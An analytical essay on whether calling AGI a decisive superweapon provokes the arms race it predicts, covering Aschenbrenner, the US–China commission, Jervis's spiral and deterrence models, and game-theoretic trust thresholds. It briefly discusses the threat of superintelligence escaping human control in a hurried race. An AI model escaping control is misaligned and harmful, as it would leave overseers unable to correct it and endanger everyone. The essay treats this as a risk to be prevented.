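# Does calling AGI a superweapon provoke the arms race it predicts?

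## What the claim says and who makes it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Some American officials, company heads and analysts publicly claim that the first state to build it will gain decisive power over its rivals. This claim is the superweapon framing of AGI. Critics say that making it is dangerous whether or not it is true, because foreign leaders who hear it may speed up their own AI programmes, hide them, or consider attacking American ones. The people making the claim would then have helped cause the arms race they predicted.

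The critics make a causal claim. It is hard to assess while the two camps use the same few words in different senses, so the definitions come first.

### The terms

Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far above humans as humans are above frogs or fieldmice. They also report disagreement about timing. Respondents to a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many forecasters now expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it is already here.

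The superweapon framing depends heavily on the step from AGI to superintelligence. An AI that can do AI research could help build a better successor, which could build a better one still, and so on, a process called an intelligence explosion. If that happens quickly, a state that starts a few months ahead could end up too far ahead for rivals to catch. If it happens slowly, rivals have time to copy, steal or catch up, and a lead in AI looks more like a lead in any other technology.

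A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, which requires much more than being ahead. The United States has led the world in many military technologies without being able to dictate terms to Russia or China, because both have nuclear weapons.

A race here means two or more states speeding up because of each other, beyond what each would do for its own reasons. Two countries that both spend heavily on AI to raise productivity are not racing, however fast their spending grows. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Their writers largely agreed that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a type of weapon. They tend to call it a technology race, which may include a narrower arms race over military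 AI.

The last idea is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. A government that builds data centres to defend against foreign hackers could also use them to train hacking tools, and its neighbours cannot easily tell which it intends. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI makes this worse than usual because analysts cannot count it as they count planes or missiles, and tests of AI capabilities are imprecise.

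### The chain of five links

With those terms in hand, the critics' argument comes out as a sequence of events:

1. A prominent actor, such as a president, an official commission or a well-connected analyst, declares that AGI will be decisive.
2. Leaders of a rival state hear this and believe either the claim or the intention behind it.
3. They accelerate their own work, hide it, or consider attack.
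4. The declarer takes their response as proof that the declaration was right.
5. The race ends up larger than it would have been had the declarer kept quiet.

A foreign leader who regards superintelligence as science fiction might still conclude from a call for American dominance that Washington means him harm. Because he has learned nothing about the technology, he may respond with missiles or trade restrictions as readily as with AI. A leader who accepts the claim that AGI is a superweapon, by contrast, has a reason to build AGI.

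Taking the rival's response as proof turns a single reaction into a loop. Without that step, the rival speeds up once and the process stops. The claim ends with a comparison to a world in which nobody made the declaration, which no observer can make directly. Evidence that a rival accelerated after a speech does not establish that the speech caused the acceleration.

The sociologist Robert K. Merton named this kind of process in his 1948 essay "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy". He defined it as a false account of a situation that prompts new behaviour, which then makes the account come true. His best-known illustration is a sound bank that fails because a rumour that it is insolvent leads depositors to rush to withdraw their money. Merton added that the prophet will then point to what happened as proof of having been right all along, as the declarer does in the chain above.

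Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy fits the superweapon framing less neatly than its critics suggest, because the framing usually combines two predictions: that AGI will give its first owner dominance, and that rivals are racing to get it. Only the second can fulfil itself, because talk can start a race but can't give AGI an ability it would otherwise lack, such as finding submarines in the deep ocean if a superintelligence turns out to be unable to do so.

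Merton also required the belief to be false at the outset, and the critics differ, often without noticing, on whether this one was. On the strong reading of their argument, the words create a race where there was none. On the weak reading, they intensify a race already under way. Suppose a government would spend 10 units a year on advanced AI if it had no rivals, the same or more once it saw what a rival was building, and possibly a different amount once it also heard the rival's declaration. If the three figures are 10, 10 and 15, the declaration created the race. If they are 10, 13 and 15, it enlarged an existing race. If they are 10, 15 and 15, it had no effect. An outsider would see only the 15 in every case, but the policy advice differs. Silence would have prevented the race in the first case, reduced it in the second and made no difference in the third.

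### The declarations

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea of a decisive strategic advantage into the debate. Bostrom asked whether one AI project might get far enough ahead of the rest to achieve complete world domination, and thought that a fast enough intelligence explosion made this likely. He described this as a hazard and did not urge any state to pursue it. The leading project in his analysis need not belong to a state.

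Politicians reached a similar view without the theory. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world". *Killer Apps* (2019), an essay from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, opens with that quotation and adds that the view had become commonplace in global capitals. So the framing is not purely American, whoever has promoted it most.

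The fullest statement of the claim came in June 2024 from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in a long essay series titled *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he called superintelligence the most powerful weapon mankind will ever have developed and wrote that "the United States must win". He argued that billions of automated scientists, each smarter than any human scientist, would work day and night on military research and compress decades of progress into a few years. As an example of what such a lead is worth, he cited the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, with 292 coalition dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as lopsided an advantage, and that a lead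 of months might be enough if the intelligence explosion were rapid.

Aschenbrenner saw that nuclear weapons are the obvious objection, since a state that can destroy its attacker's cities is hard to dominate. He replied that better sensors could locate submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage warheads, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that a nuclear power could adopt countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others think espionage would soon wipe out any lead. These are objections to the truth of the claim, but rival leaders who believe it will react the same way even if it is false.

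Aschenbrenner conceded that Chinese firms had made a far smaller bet on AI than American ones, and that he did not know Beijing's intentions. He nonetheless advised Americans to assume they would face a "full-throated Chinese AGI effort". He thought soaring revenues, trillion-dollar data centres and AI systems that begin to automate software engineering would set it off. On that account, the Chinese leadership would react to what American companies build even if no one had written about superweapons. He also acknowledged that his picture implies a danger, because if everyone believes the leader will soon be out of reach, there is a big incentive to disable the leader's computing clusters first.

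Official bodies have been vaguer. On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress but cannot spend money itself, published its annual report. An AGI programme was the top recommendation of 32, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. In the chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the commissioners asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. They wanted long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating from the defence secretary for the necessary equipment, to give the project national priority.

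The commissioners defined AGI as systems as good as humans or better in every cognitive domain, which would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", so their AGI already overlaps with superintelligence. They wrote that whichever country secures a lead in key technologies will tip the balance of power in its favour, and they had in mind quantum computing, biotechnology and batteries as well as AI. This claim is broader than Aschenbrenner's, but tipping the balance is much less than complete dominance. Their key findings on AI describe numerous Chinese efforts to develop advanced models, some led by the government and some ostensibly private, but do not mention a Chinese programme aimed at AGI.

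The White House adopted the language of racing in July 2025 with *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The plan describes a contest for global dominance in AI, in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and reap the economic and military benefits. This is closer to how governments talk about telecoms than to how they talk about bombs, though a foreign reader might still focus on the word "dominance".

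President Trump gave the shortest version in September 2026, when he wrote on social media, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump on AI* reproduces the post, in which he also asserted that the United States was leading China and everyone else and would continue to. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for slower development, and Chitwood (2026) reported in *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown* that Trump rejected the idea and belittled him. Trump did not specify what the winner would gain, which might be markets, prestige or control of the world.

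The declarations grow less precise as the speakers grow more powerful. A private analyst wrote of disarming nuclear states, while the president wrote a slogan. This both supports and weakens the critics' argument. Foreign leaders presumably listen more to a president than to an essayist, but his slogan gives them little technical reason to believe that AGI is decisive. They learn more from it about his attitude to China.

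### The critics

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) predates all the American declarations above except Bostrom's book. It distinguishes the risks of the race narrative from those of an actual race. These risks include developers cutting corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict. In the paper's account, the narrative also reflected real changes in strategy, as industry laboratories competed for scarce researchers and states such as China announced ambitious goals for leadership in AI. This is the weak reading, which allows that competition and rhetoric can cause each other. The CNAS essay, published a year later, argued more bluntly that the narrative of an AI arms race rests on a mistaken view of the risks and "introduces significant new risks as a result".

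Neither work sets out the whole chain. Werner (2024) came closest in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, published two months after Aschenbrenner's essay. She argued that American laboratories and investors address their warnings about China to Washington, but Chinese leaders hear them too. If those leaders accepted the premise that falling behind means permanent subjugation, their logical response would be to catch up or, failing that, to stop the leader, perhaps by disrupting the production of advanced chips or by moving against Taiwan. Each Chinese step would then make Western governments feel more justified in their own. She called the result a self-fulfilling prophecy. Werner says that she too believes AI is too powerful to let rivals have the advantage.

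Werner's argument depends on Chinese leaders accepting the premise, but the reactions she documents are to American actions rather than to that premise. China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two raw materials for chips, and in May 2024 announced a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund. Werner presents both as retaliation for American limits on chip sales. The fund was also the third of its kind in a decade, so the policy behind it is older than the change in industry rhetoric, which she dates to the two years before she wrote.

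Rendall and colleagues, who published in October 2026 and had far more American rhetoric to go on, reached a similar position. They argue that a race carries three dangers: the United States might lose it, it might trigger a war, and humanity might lose control of the AI because governments in a hurry cut back on safety. They do not think China is currently racing to superintelligence, at least judging by its public words and conduct. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Cave's co-author in 2018, who holds that the story of a China locked in such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They are also not sure that Washington is racing consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. But they warn that China "may feel compelled" to race if the narrative takes hold.

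This is the strong reading, stated as a forecast, and its most important step is thinly supported. For the claim that the American narrative will compel China to race, Rendall and colleagues cite only an essay in which Werner reasons about what Chinese leaders would do but gives no evidence that they have done it. Elsewhere in the same paper, they name a different cause, writing that the "very possibility" that the first state to reach superintelligence could take over the world risks setting off a security dilemma and an arms race. If that possibility is enough, Chinese leaders can recognize it for themselves, and American speeches would at most make the race start sooner.

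## The spiral model and the deterrence model

Whether American talk of a superweapon makes China race depends partly on what China's leaders want. If they mainly want security, a call for American dominance gives them a new reason to speed up. If they want dominance, they already have a reason, and American silence would only help them. The political scientist Robert Jervis set out these two views of a rival, the spiral model and the deterrence model respectively, in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. People who argue about an AGI race nearly always assume one of them.

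### What each model assumes

In the spiral model, the rival wants only security, and the typical mistake is to threaten it. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (2017), a set of MIT teaching notes on Jervis's book, describes the steps. One state threatens or punishes another, expecting better behaviour. This frightens or angers the other state, which widens its aims or becomes readier to fight for them. The first state decides it was too mild and makes stronger threats. Two countries with only minor differences can end up at war this way, so conciliation is the better policy.

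In the deterrence model the rival is ambitious, and the typical mistake is to give way. A state makes a concession to satisfy the rival, the rival concludes that its threats worked, and it asks for more. When the conceding state finally draws a line, the rival takes this for a bluff and goes too far. The better policy is firmness from the start. (Deterrence theory in general does not assume that every rival is ambitious, though this model does.)

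Werner follows the spiral model when he argues that Chinese leaders would respond to the prospect of subjugation by trying to catch up. Aschenbrenner follows the deterrence model when he advises assuming an all-out Chinese effort and reaching AGI first. If he is right, calling AGI decisive does Americans little harm, while acting as though it were not could harm them a great deal.

Neither policy is a safe default. Jervis (1978) recalled in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that the British took Hitler for a leader with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they thought had caused the First World War. Their policy would have suited a Germany that wanted only security, but it was disastrous with the Germany they faced.

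In the same article, Jervis used naval history to illustrate the security dilemma. Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, but any navy big enough for that could also seize German colonies and trade. When Germany built its own fleet, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, complained that it could open Britain to conquest, while no British naval victory would bring Britain closer to Berlin. He was right about the German fleet but overlooked the threat that the British one posed to Germany. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser 1997) describes the dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model, since states with compatible aims can end up competing even if they all act rationally.

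### Why the same evidence fits both

If Washington announced a national AGI programme and Beijing announced one a year later, the sequence would support the spiral model and the deterrence model equally well. Under the spiral model, Beijing's announcement would be a frightened government's response to a threat. Under the deterrence model, it would reveal the plans of an ambitious government, and Washington would have done well to move first.

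Jervis traced the second reaction to a failure of empathy. Leaders who know that their own weapons are defensive assume that the rival knows it too. They then infer that a rival who objects must have bad intentions, since an innocent one would have nothing to fear. In his example, a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming to be the treaty's target should remember the biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. This reasoning ruled out the possibility that Soviet protests came from fear. An American who thinks an AGI programme is plainly defensive can reason the same way about Chinese objections, and will then take a Chinese response as proof that the original warning was right.

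The MIT notes add two further explanations. People learn a flattering history of their own country at school, so they do not see why foreigners might fear it. Governments also tend to expect that a threatened state will give in, when it is more likely to resist. The hope that a show of American determination will persuade China to drop out of the race rests on that expectation.

Believers in the spiral model can also explain away evidence against it. If the United States slowed down and China did not, they could reply that the slowdown was too small or came too late to reassure China.

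Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, observed that both overestimates and underestimates of hostility have led to war, and that a state's intentions can be impossible to establish even when every relevant document is available. He thought it still uncertain whether the view of Germany that guided British policy before 1914 was correct. Soon after Hitler took power, the British official Robert Vansittart concluded that Germany would rearm to overturn the status quo. He was right, but Jervis doubted that he had reasoned better, or had more evidence, than the colleagues who were wrong.

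According to *When Is Deterrence Necessary?* (Schaub 2009), Cold War analysts inferred an adversary's intentions from its capabilities and worst-case assumptions. Applied to AI, this method would decide the question of intent in advance, because the worst case for a general-purpose technology is close to unlimited.

### How much trust restraint requires

Game theory makes the disagreement more precise. In a simple model, two states must each decide whether to race for AGI or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. A state's payoff is R if both hold back, T if it races alone, P if both race, and S if it holds back alone. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real payoffs.

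| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | R = 4 | S = 0 |
| **State races** | T = 3 | P = 2 |

With these numbers, each state likes mutual restraint best, but if its rival races, racing too (2) is better than being left behind (0). This is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, while any one may leave to chase a rabbit. In a prisoner's dilemma, T is larger than R, and racing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

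Let p be the probability, in one state's estimate, that its rival will hold back. Holding back is then worth pR + (1 − p)S on average, and racing is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Holding back is at least as good when

p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S)

and, as long as R is larger than T, this rearranges to

p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

The right-hand side is the minimum trust a state needs for restraint to make sense. With the numbers in the table, it is 2/(1 + 2), or about 0.67, so a state that thinks its rival is 75% likely to hold back will hold back too.

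The superweapon framing can alter the payoffs in two ways. First, it can make coming second look ruinous. If S falls from 0 to −6, the threshold rises to 8/(1 + 8), about 0.89, and the state with 75% trust now races, though its rival has not changed. Second, it can make winning alone look better than shared restraint. If T rises from 3 to 5, it exceeds R, and racing is best even if the state is certain that its rival will hold back.

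The framing can also lower trust. Jervis pointed out that when a hunter voices doubts about his companions, they begin to doubt him and become more likely to leave, which gives him more reason to leave. A president who declares that the winner of the AI race wins everything shows foreign listeners that he values T highly and dreads S. They have reason to expect him to race, even if they think he is wrong about the technology.

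Jervis advised a state that wants cooperation to play down what it would gain by exploiting its rival and what it would lose by being exploited, and to stress the benefits of mutual restraint and the costs of deadlock. He warned that if a rival thinks the state has no choice but to cooperate, the rival can demand concessions in return. Rivals may also disbelieve reassurances, since a state can offer them without meaning them.

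A framing can omit a possible outcome. Jervis quoted a 1903 British army memorandum on building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its writer compared a British line alone, a Russian line alone and lines on both sides, then recommended building without considering that neither country might build. People who say that either America or China will be first to get superintelligence also leave out the possibility that neither will build it.

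How bad S is depends on how easily one state could destroy another. Jervis thought that fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma most strongly, and that states able to survive a surprise can wait and see. American opponents of a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb thought their country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead. A supporter answered, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." Nuclear arsenals that can survive a first strike now provide such a margin, but it would disappear if superintelligence could disarm nuclear states, as Aschenbrenner claims.

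Such a claim can do damage even if it is false. Before 1914 most European decision-makers believed that attackers had the advantage, which trenches and machine guns later proved wrong. Governments adjusted their defence budgets sharply in response to one another, and Jervis thought that Lewis Fry Richardson's equations, which treat each side's arms spending as a response to the other's, fit the period well.

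### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the superweapon framing and use it to argue against racing. They grant two assumptions that they say any argument for racing needs. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. This would require a sudden leap in capabilities, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and the ability to defeat nuclear deterrents. The second is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence would mean, and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman do not defend either assumption, but they argue that if both hold, racing is self-defeating for three reasons.

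The first is war, because a state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack its rival's data centres and chip plants before the project succeeds. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the racing state to avoid this. Its rivals might not grasp what is at stake, but then it has no one to race against. It might keep the project secret, but that is unlikely at such a scale, since spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project. Or its rivals might think they could win the race, but then the race is close and leaves no spare time for safety.

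The next danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is in general, but they think it is worse and more probable if the assumption of decisive advantage is true. A system able to defeat any army would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and the sudden leap that would make it decisive would leave little time to develop ways to control it. A race also pulls people and money away from that work.

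Finally, whoever controls such a system could overpower their own country's institutions, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

All three dangers make racing less attractive, even for a state that races alone. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the game is a trust dilemma, in which each state would hold back if it were confident that the other would. Their illustrative payoffs fit this conclusion only if the column player's number comes first in each cell. On that reading, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. The threshold is then 1/9, so a state would need to be only about 11% confident that its rival would hold back.

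That figure is too optimistic. Katzke and Futerman argue that verification could be far from perfect because mutual restraint is so much better than mutual racing. But the threshold depends instead on what a state loses by holding back when its rival races (P − S) and what it loses by racing when its rival holds back (R − T). A decisive advantage for the rival makes S very low, which raises the threshold.

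Katzke and Futerman give an example of how confident a state must be in its rival before it holds back. The United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10% risk of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not, and regards Chinese dominance as just as bad as loss of control, so it builds. By the same arithmetic, it would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would not build it. Counting the risks of war and domestic tyranny lowers that threshold. If racing carried a total risk of 40%, for example, 60% confidence would be enough. A treaty would need good inspection, but not perfect inspection.

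Katzke and Futerman think good inspection is feasible. A superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites could see, and inspectors could check it without learning much about the rest of a country's armed forces. They concede that inspection would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use far fewer chips. They may also overrate how easily inspectors could tell such a project from civilian work, because the companies closest to building superintelligence also sell AI services to the public.

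Katzke and Futerman's argument complicates the critics' case against the superweapon framing. A foreign leader who accepted the framing and everything they derive from it would have strong reasons to seek a treaty. The danger comes from a leader who believes that the winner takes all but not that the winner might be attacked or lose control of the AGI.

### Leaders who would rather win alone

Katzke and Futerman assume that states want to survive and do not seek to dominate. A leader who expected a controlled superintelligence to make his country supreme might value winning alone (T) above any shared restraint (R), even after accounting for the risks. In that case, no amount of trust would help.

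*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, calculates when the race becomes a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if its rival does too. Suppose the outcome in which nobody builds superintelligence is worth zero, winning is worth W, doom is worth D (a negative number), and d is the chance that a superintelligence escapes control. Racing against a rival that holds back is then worth (1 − d)W + dD. This is below zero, and so worse than mutual restraint, when d is larger than W/(W + |D|). That threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if doom is 99 times as bad.

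How bad it is to lose the race does not appear in that formula, so alarm about a Chinese victory cannot turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. It can, however, make cooperation much harder. Suppose the risk of doom is 20% and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing to the rival is as bad as winning is good, the payoffs in the post imply that a state must be at least 44% confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If losing is as bad as doom, it must be at least 80% confident.

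Some readers of the post doubted that leaders weigh the outcomes this way. One suggested that winning might be as good as doom would be bad, and that an individual might think rapid progress will decide whether they die of old age or live more or less forever. The teacher replied that this might influence the heads of AI companies but probably not people in government. If the teacher is right, T is more likely to exceed R for a chief executive than for a president, though presidents have other reasons to want to win.

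*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American policy institute RAND, presents a formal model of a race between two countries. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one country will build AGI and receive a payoff of A, and the other will receive B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still builds AGI with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

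Before counting the danger, a country expects to gain (0.5 − x)(A − B) from accelerating alone. If that gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries accelerate. If it is smaller, the game is a stag hunt, and both restraint and racing are stable. So the paper's title describes one of the two cases, and the other matches Katzke and Futerman's. In the stag hunt, the trust threshold is (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c.

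Illustrative values of A = 10, x = 0.2 and c = 2.4 show the effect of the superweapon framing. If coming second is worth 6, because the loser can still buy or copy most of the technology, each country needs 50% trust in the other. If second place is worth 3, each needs about 88%. If second place is worth 1, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

In the RAND model, then, fear of losing can change the type of game, which it could not do in the LessWrong model, because restraint means something different in each. In the LessWrong model, if both sides hold back, nobody builds superintelligence and nobody loses. In the RAND model, both sides only slow down and one still gets AGI first, so each has an even chance of losing even if both cooperate fully. The more they fear coming second, the less attractive cooperation becomes. Calling AGI a superweapon would therefore undermine a treaty to halt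 less than a treaty to proceed carefully, though governments may find it much harder to agree to halt.

Abraham and colleagues also let the two countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, because the ordinary returns from AI in the meantime then matter more. Announcing that AGI is imminent therefore weakens the case for restraint, apart from any effect of announcing that it is decisive. It can help if each country threatens to accelerate permanently should the other accelerate even once. When AGI is distant, this threat works if both countries earn more in the meantime by going slowly than by accelerating together. That may not be true while customers pay well for the newest models.

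The result also depends on danger in a later RAND model, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). Root found that cumulative risks from misuse, misaligned systems or proliferation could create conditions for cooperation.

Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries are alike and agree about the benefits and risks, but acknowledge that neither may be true. The United States may care more about building the most advanced models, and China more about spreading them through its economy. In that case America could be in a prisoner's dilemma while China was in a stag hunt. America would race whatever China did, and China would race only because it correctly expected America to. An outsider might blame both equally, although China would have preferred mutual restraint.

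### Telling fear from greed

Which model applies depends on facts about both governments. Charles Glaser distinguishes security seekers, which take risks only when they feel threatened, from greedy states, which would expand even if they were safe. A state can be both greedy and insecure. Threats and concessions both make such a state more dangerous, so each model is partly right about it.

Andrew Kydd is more sceptical of the spiral model. In his 1997 article "Sheep in Sheep's Clothing" he argued that security seekers seldom fight one another, because they can usually show that they only want security. Other states can judge their motives from their ideology, their treatment of minorities and weaker neighbours, and their policy on arms and arms control. Treatment of weak neighbours is revealing because they pose little danger, so fear does little to explain bullying them. In later work Kydd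 argued that rational states are more likely to converge on correct beliefs about each other than on mistaken ones. On that view, deep distrust between two governments is some evidence that at least one of them is untrustworthy.

Analysts in Beijing or Washington who applied Kydd's test could find evidence of greed in the other country. Chinese coastguard ships have fired water cannon at Philippine boats in disputed waters, and Beijing claims Taiwan. In January 2025 Donald Trump declined to rule out using force to acquire Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, an American ally. According to the MIT notes, analysts should also ask whether a state sees itself as an aggressor, because firmness is safest against one that does. Chinese leaders regard Taiwan as their own territory, so they are more likely to see American firmness over Taiwan as provocation.

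General ambition does not show that a state wants AGI in order to dominate. Stronger evidence would be Beijing funding a project aimed at superintelligence, beyond what it would need for economic growth. The Commission that called for an American Manhattan Project listed many Chinese AI efforts but no such programme. A greedy government convinced that AGI was decisive would probably have one. So either China's leaders are less greedy than the deterrence model supposes, or they don't believe that AGI is decisive. The superweapon framing is most dangerous in the second case, because it might persuade a government that wants dominance that AGI is the way to get it.

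The most important question about the United States is whether it would give up its lead if China verifiably stopped. Calls for "global dominance", and for the "robust military superiority" that Katzke and Futerman quote from Amodei, suggest that it would not. But Washington has repeatedly loosened controls on chip exports, which suggests that it would, since a government set on permanent superiority would have little reason to sell its rival the means of catching up.

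There is a case for firmness even towards a peaceful China. According to the MIT notes, concessions are riskier when they add to the other side's power, because a stronger state may adopt larger aims. Conceding a lead in AI that speeds up AI research would be an extreme case. Jervis similarly warned that leaders who want only security cannot bind their successors. An American who fully trusts China's present leaders could still hesitate to let China get far ahead, and a Chinese official could have the same worry about the United States.

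An offer to accept inspections would therefore reveal more about a state's aims than an assessment of its character would. Letting foreigners check its largest data centres would have some drawbacks for a state that seeks security, but a state secretly racing for dominance would lose its main hope of achieving it. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because a government with no AGI project might still want to keep inspectors away from its other secrets.

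## Whether rivals answer words or costly acts

Speeches reveal much less about a state's aims than an offer to accept inspections would. A president can say that America will win the AI race whether he or she is determined to build AGI first or only wants public approval and a bigger science budget. A foreign government that knows this may ignore race talk. In that case, American declarations would provoke nobody, and only American actions could speed up a rival's programme.

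### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk means statements that carry no penalty for the speaker, so a bluffer could make them too. It should change few minds, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose Chinese analysts think there is a 30% chance that Washington wants lasting dominance through AI. They expect a government with that aim to give speeches about winning the race 90% of the time, and a government without it to do so 80% of the time, because the theme is popular at home. Hearing such a speech raises their estimate only to about 33%. If Washington instead does something expensive that a government seeking dominance would do 60% of the time and any other government only 10% of the time, their estimate rises from 30% to 72%.

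However, an act is not informative just because it is expensive. American companies spend enormous sums on data centres, but they expect to make a profit, so they would probably do much the same under a government with no interest in dominance. Their spending is therefore poor evidence of what Washington wants, though it is good evidence of what the companies believe about AI.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for a leader to send a costly signal. He can sink costs by paying up front, for example to mobilise troops, or tie his hands by arranging to suffer later if he fails to follow through, typically because voters would punish him for backing down. In Fearon's game model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, because they lose nothing if the rival gives way, but this also carries a greater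 risk of war, because a leader whose rival stands firm will suffer if he backs down. Slantchev argues that military moves do both, since they cost money and make it harder to back down. A national AGI project would probably work in the same way, as it would create contractors and agencies with an interest in keeping it going.

By this reasoning, a public promise to beat China could become a costly signal if voters punished a president for breaking it. The Trump administration promised to win the race while loosening controls on chip sales to China, which suggests that voters don't punish this, or at least that presidents don't expect them to.

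### How governments have read each other

Governments do not always reason as the theory says they should. Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) examined how British leaders judged Nazi Germany's intentions in the 1930s, and how the Carter and second Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union's. In a 2013 article on the same cases, she used interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents to test whether leaders judged an adversary by its military strength, by its costly behaviour (such as invasions and treaties), or by whatever fitted their expectations and struck them vividly, especially in personal meetings. She checked whether the leaders' views changed when the adversary's conduct did, and whether they gave that conduct as their reason. Expectations and vivid impressions explained the leaders' judgements best.

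The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, a costly act, drastically changed Carter's view of the Soviet Union. But officials often disagreed about what the same act meant. Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, still considered the Soviets merely opportunistic after Afghanistan, while his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had quickly interpreted their earlier moves as expansionist. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, did not change his mind about Soviet intentions even after Mikhail Gorbachev made costly concessions. Leaders were also sometimes greatly influenced by words that should have had no effect. Neville Chamberlain and his colleagues repeatedly relied on Hitler's private assurances, and private meetings with Gorbachev helped persuade Reagan that the Soviet concessions meant something.

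Intelligence agencies mostly counted weapons. In April 1938 the British chiefs of staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. American analysts sometimes used assumptions about Soviet intentions to predict Soviet forces, then used the predicted forces to infer Soviet intentions. An agency would make the same mistake if it assumed that a rival wants AGI, used that assumption to estimate the rival's future AI clusters, and then treated the estimate as evidence that the rival wants AGI.

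These findings apply only partly to speeches about AGI. The influential words in the 1930s and 1980s were private, and Yarhi-Milo left out public statements that might hurt leaders with voters. The governments she studied as observers were all democracies, because other governments' archives are too thin for such a study. If Chinese leaders are like the leaders she studied, what Trump tells Xi Jinping in person matters more than what he posts online.

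Robert Trager's book *Diplomacy* (2017) also examines private messages, using a much larger body of British records, the Foreign Office communications from 1855 to July 1914. According to *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable XI-16* (Maddux, Hall and colleagues, 2020), Trager found that a private message can be credible when sending it creates a risk that a bluffer would avoid. In 1859, when Austria and the Italian kingdom of Piedmont-Sardinia had forces near their common border, the Austrians privately refused a compromise in which both would pull back and insisted that the Piedmontese move first. This gave up an acceptable deal and risked a war, so the British ambassador concluded that the Austrians would not give in. A state can also show that it is serious by telling a rival that it will obstruct the rival's plans, since this invites countermeasures.

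Two reviewers doubted how widely this applies. Todd Hall pointed out that Europe's diplomats shared rules and expectations that later governments may not share. Anne Sartori noted that dispatches may not record what diplomats thought, because they wrote partly to impress their superiors.

Trager's argument implies that whether rivals react to the superweapon framing or ignore it, the pattern could sustain itself. If calling AGI a superweapon provokes rivals, a government that knows this takes a risk each time it says so, which gives rivals some reason to believe it and react. If rivals ignore the statement, it carries no risk, and they are right to ignore it. For the risk to make the statement believable, though, the speaker must see the danger and stand to suffer from it, which is truer of a president than of a company head whose investors like to hear that AGI will be decisive.

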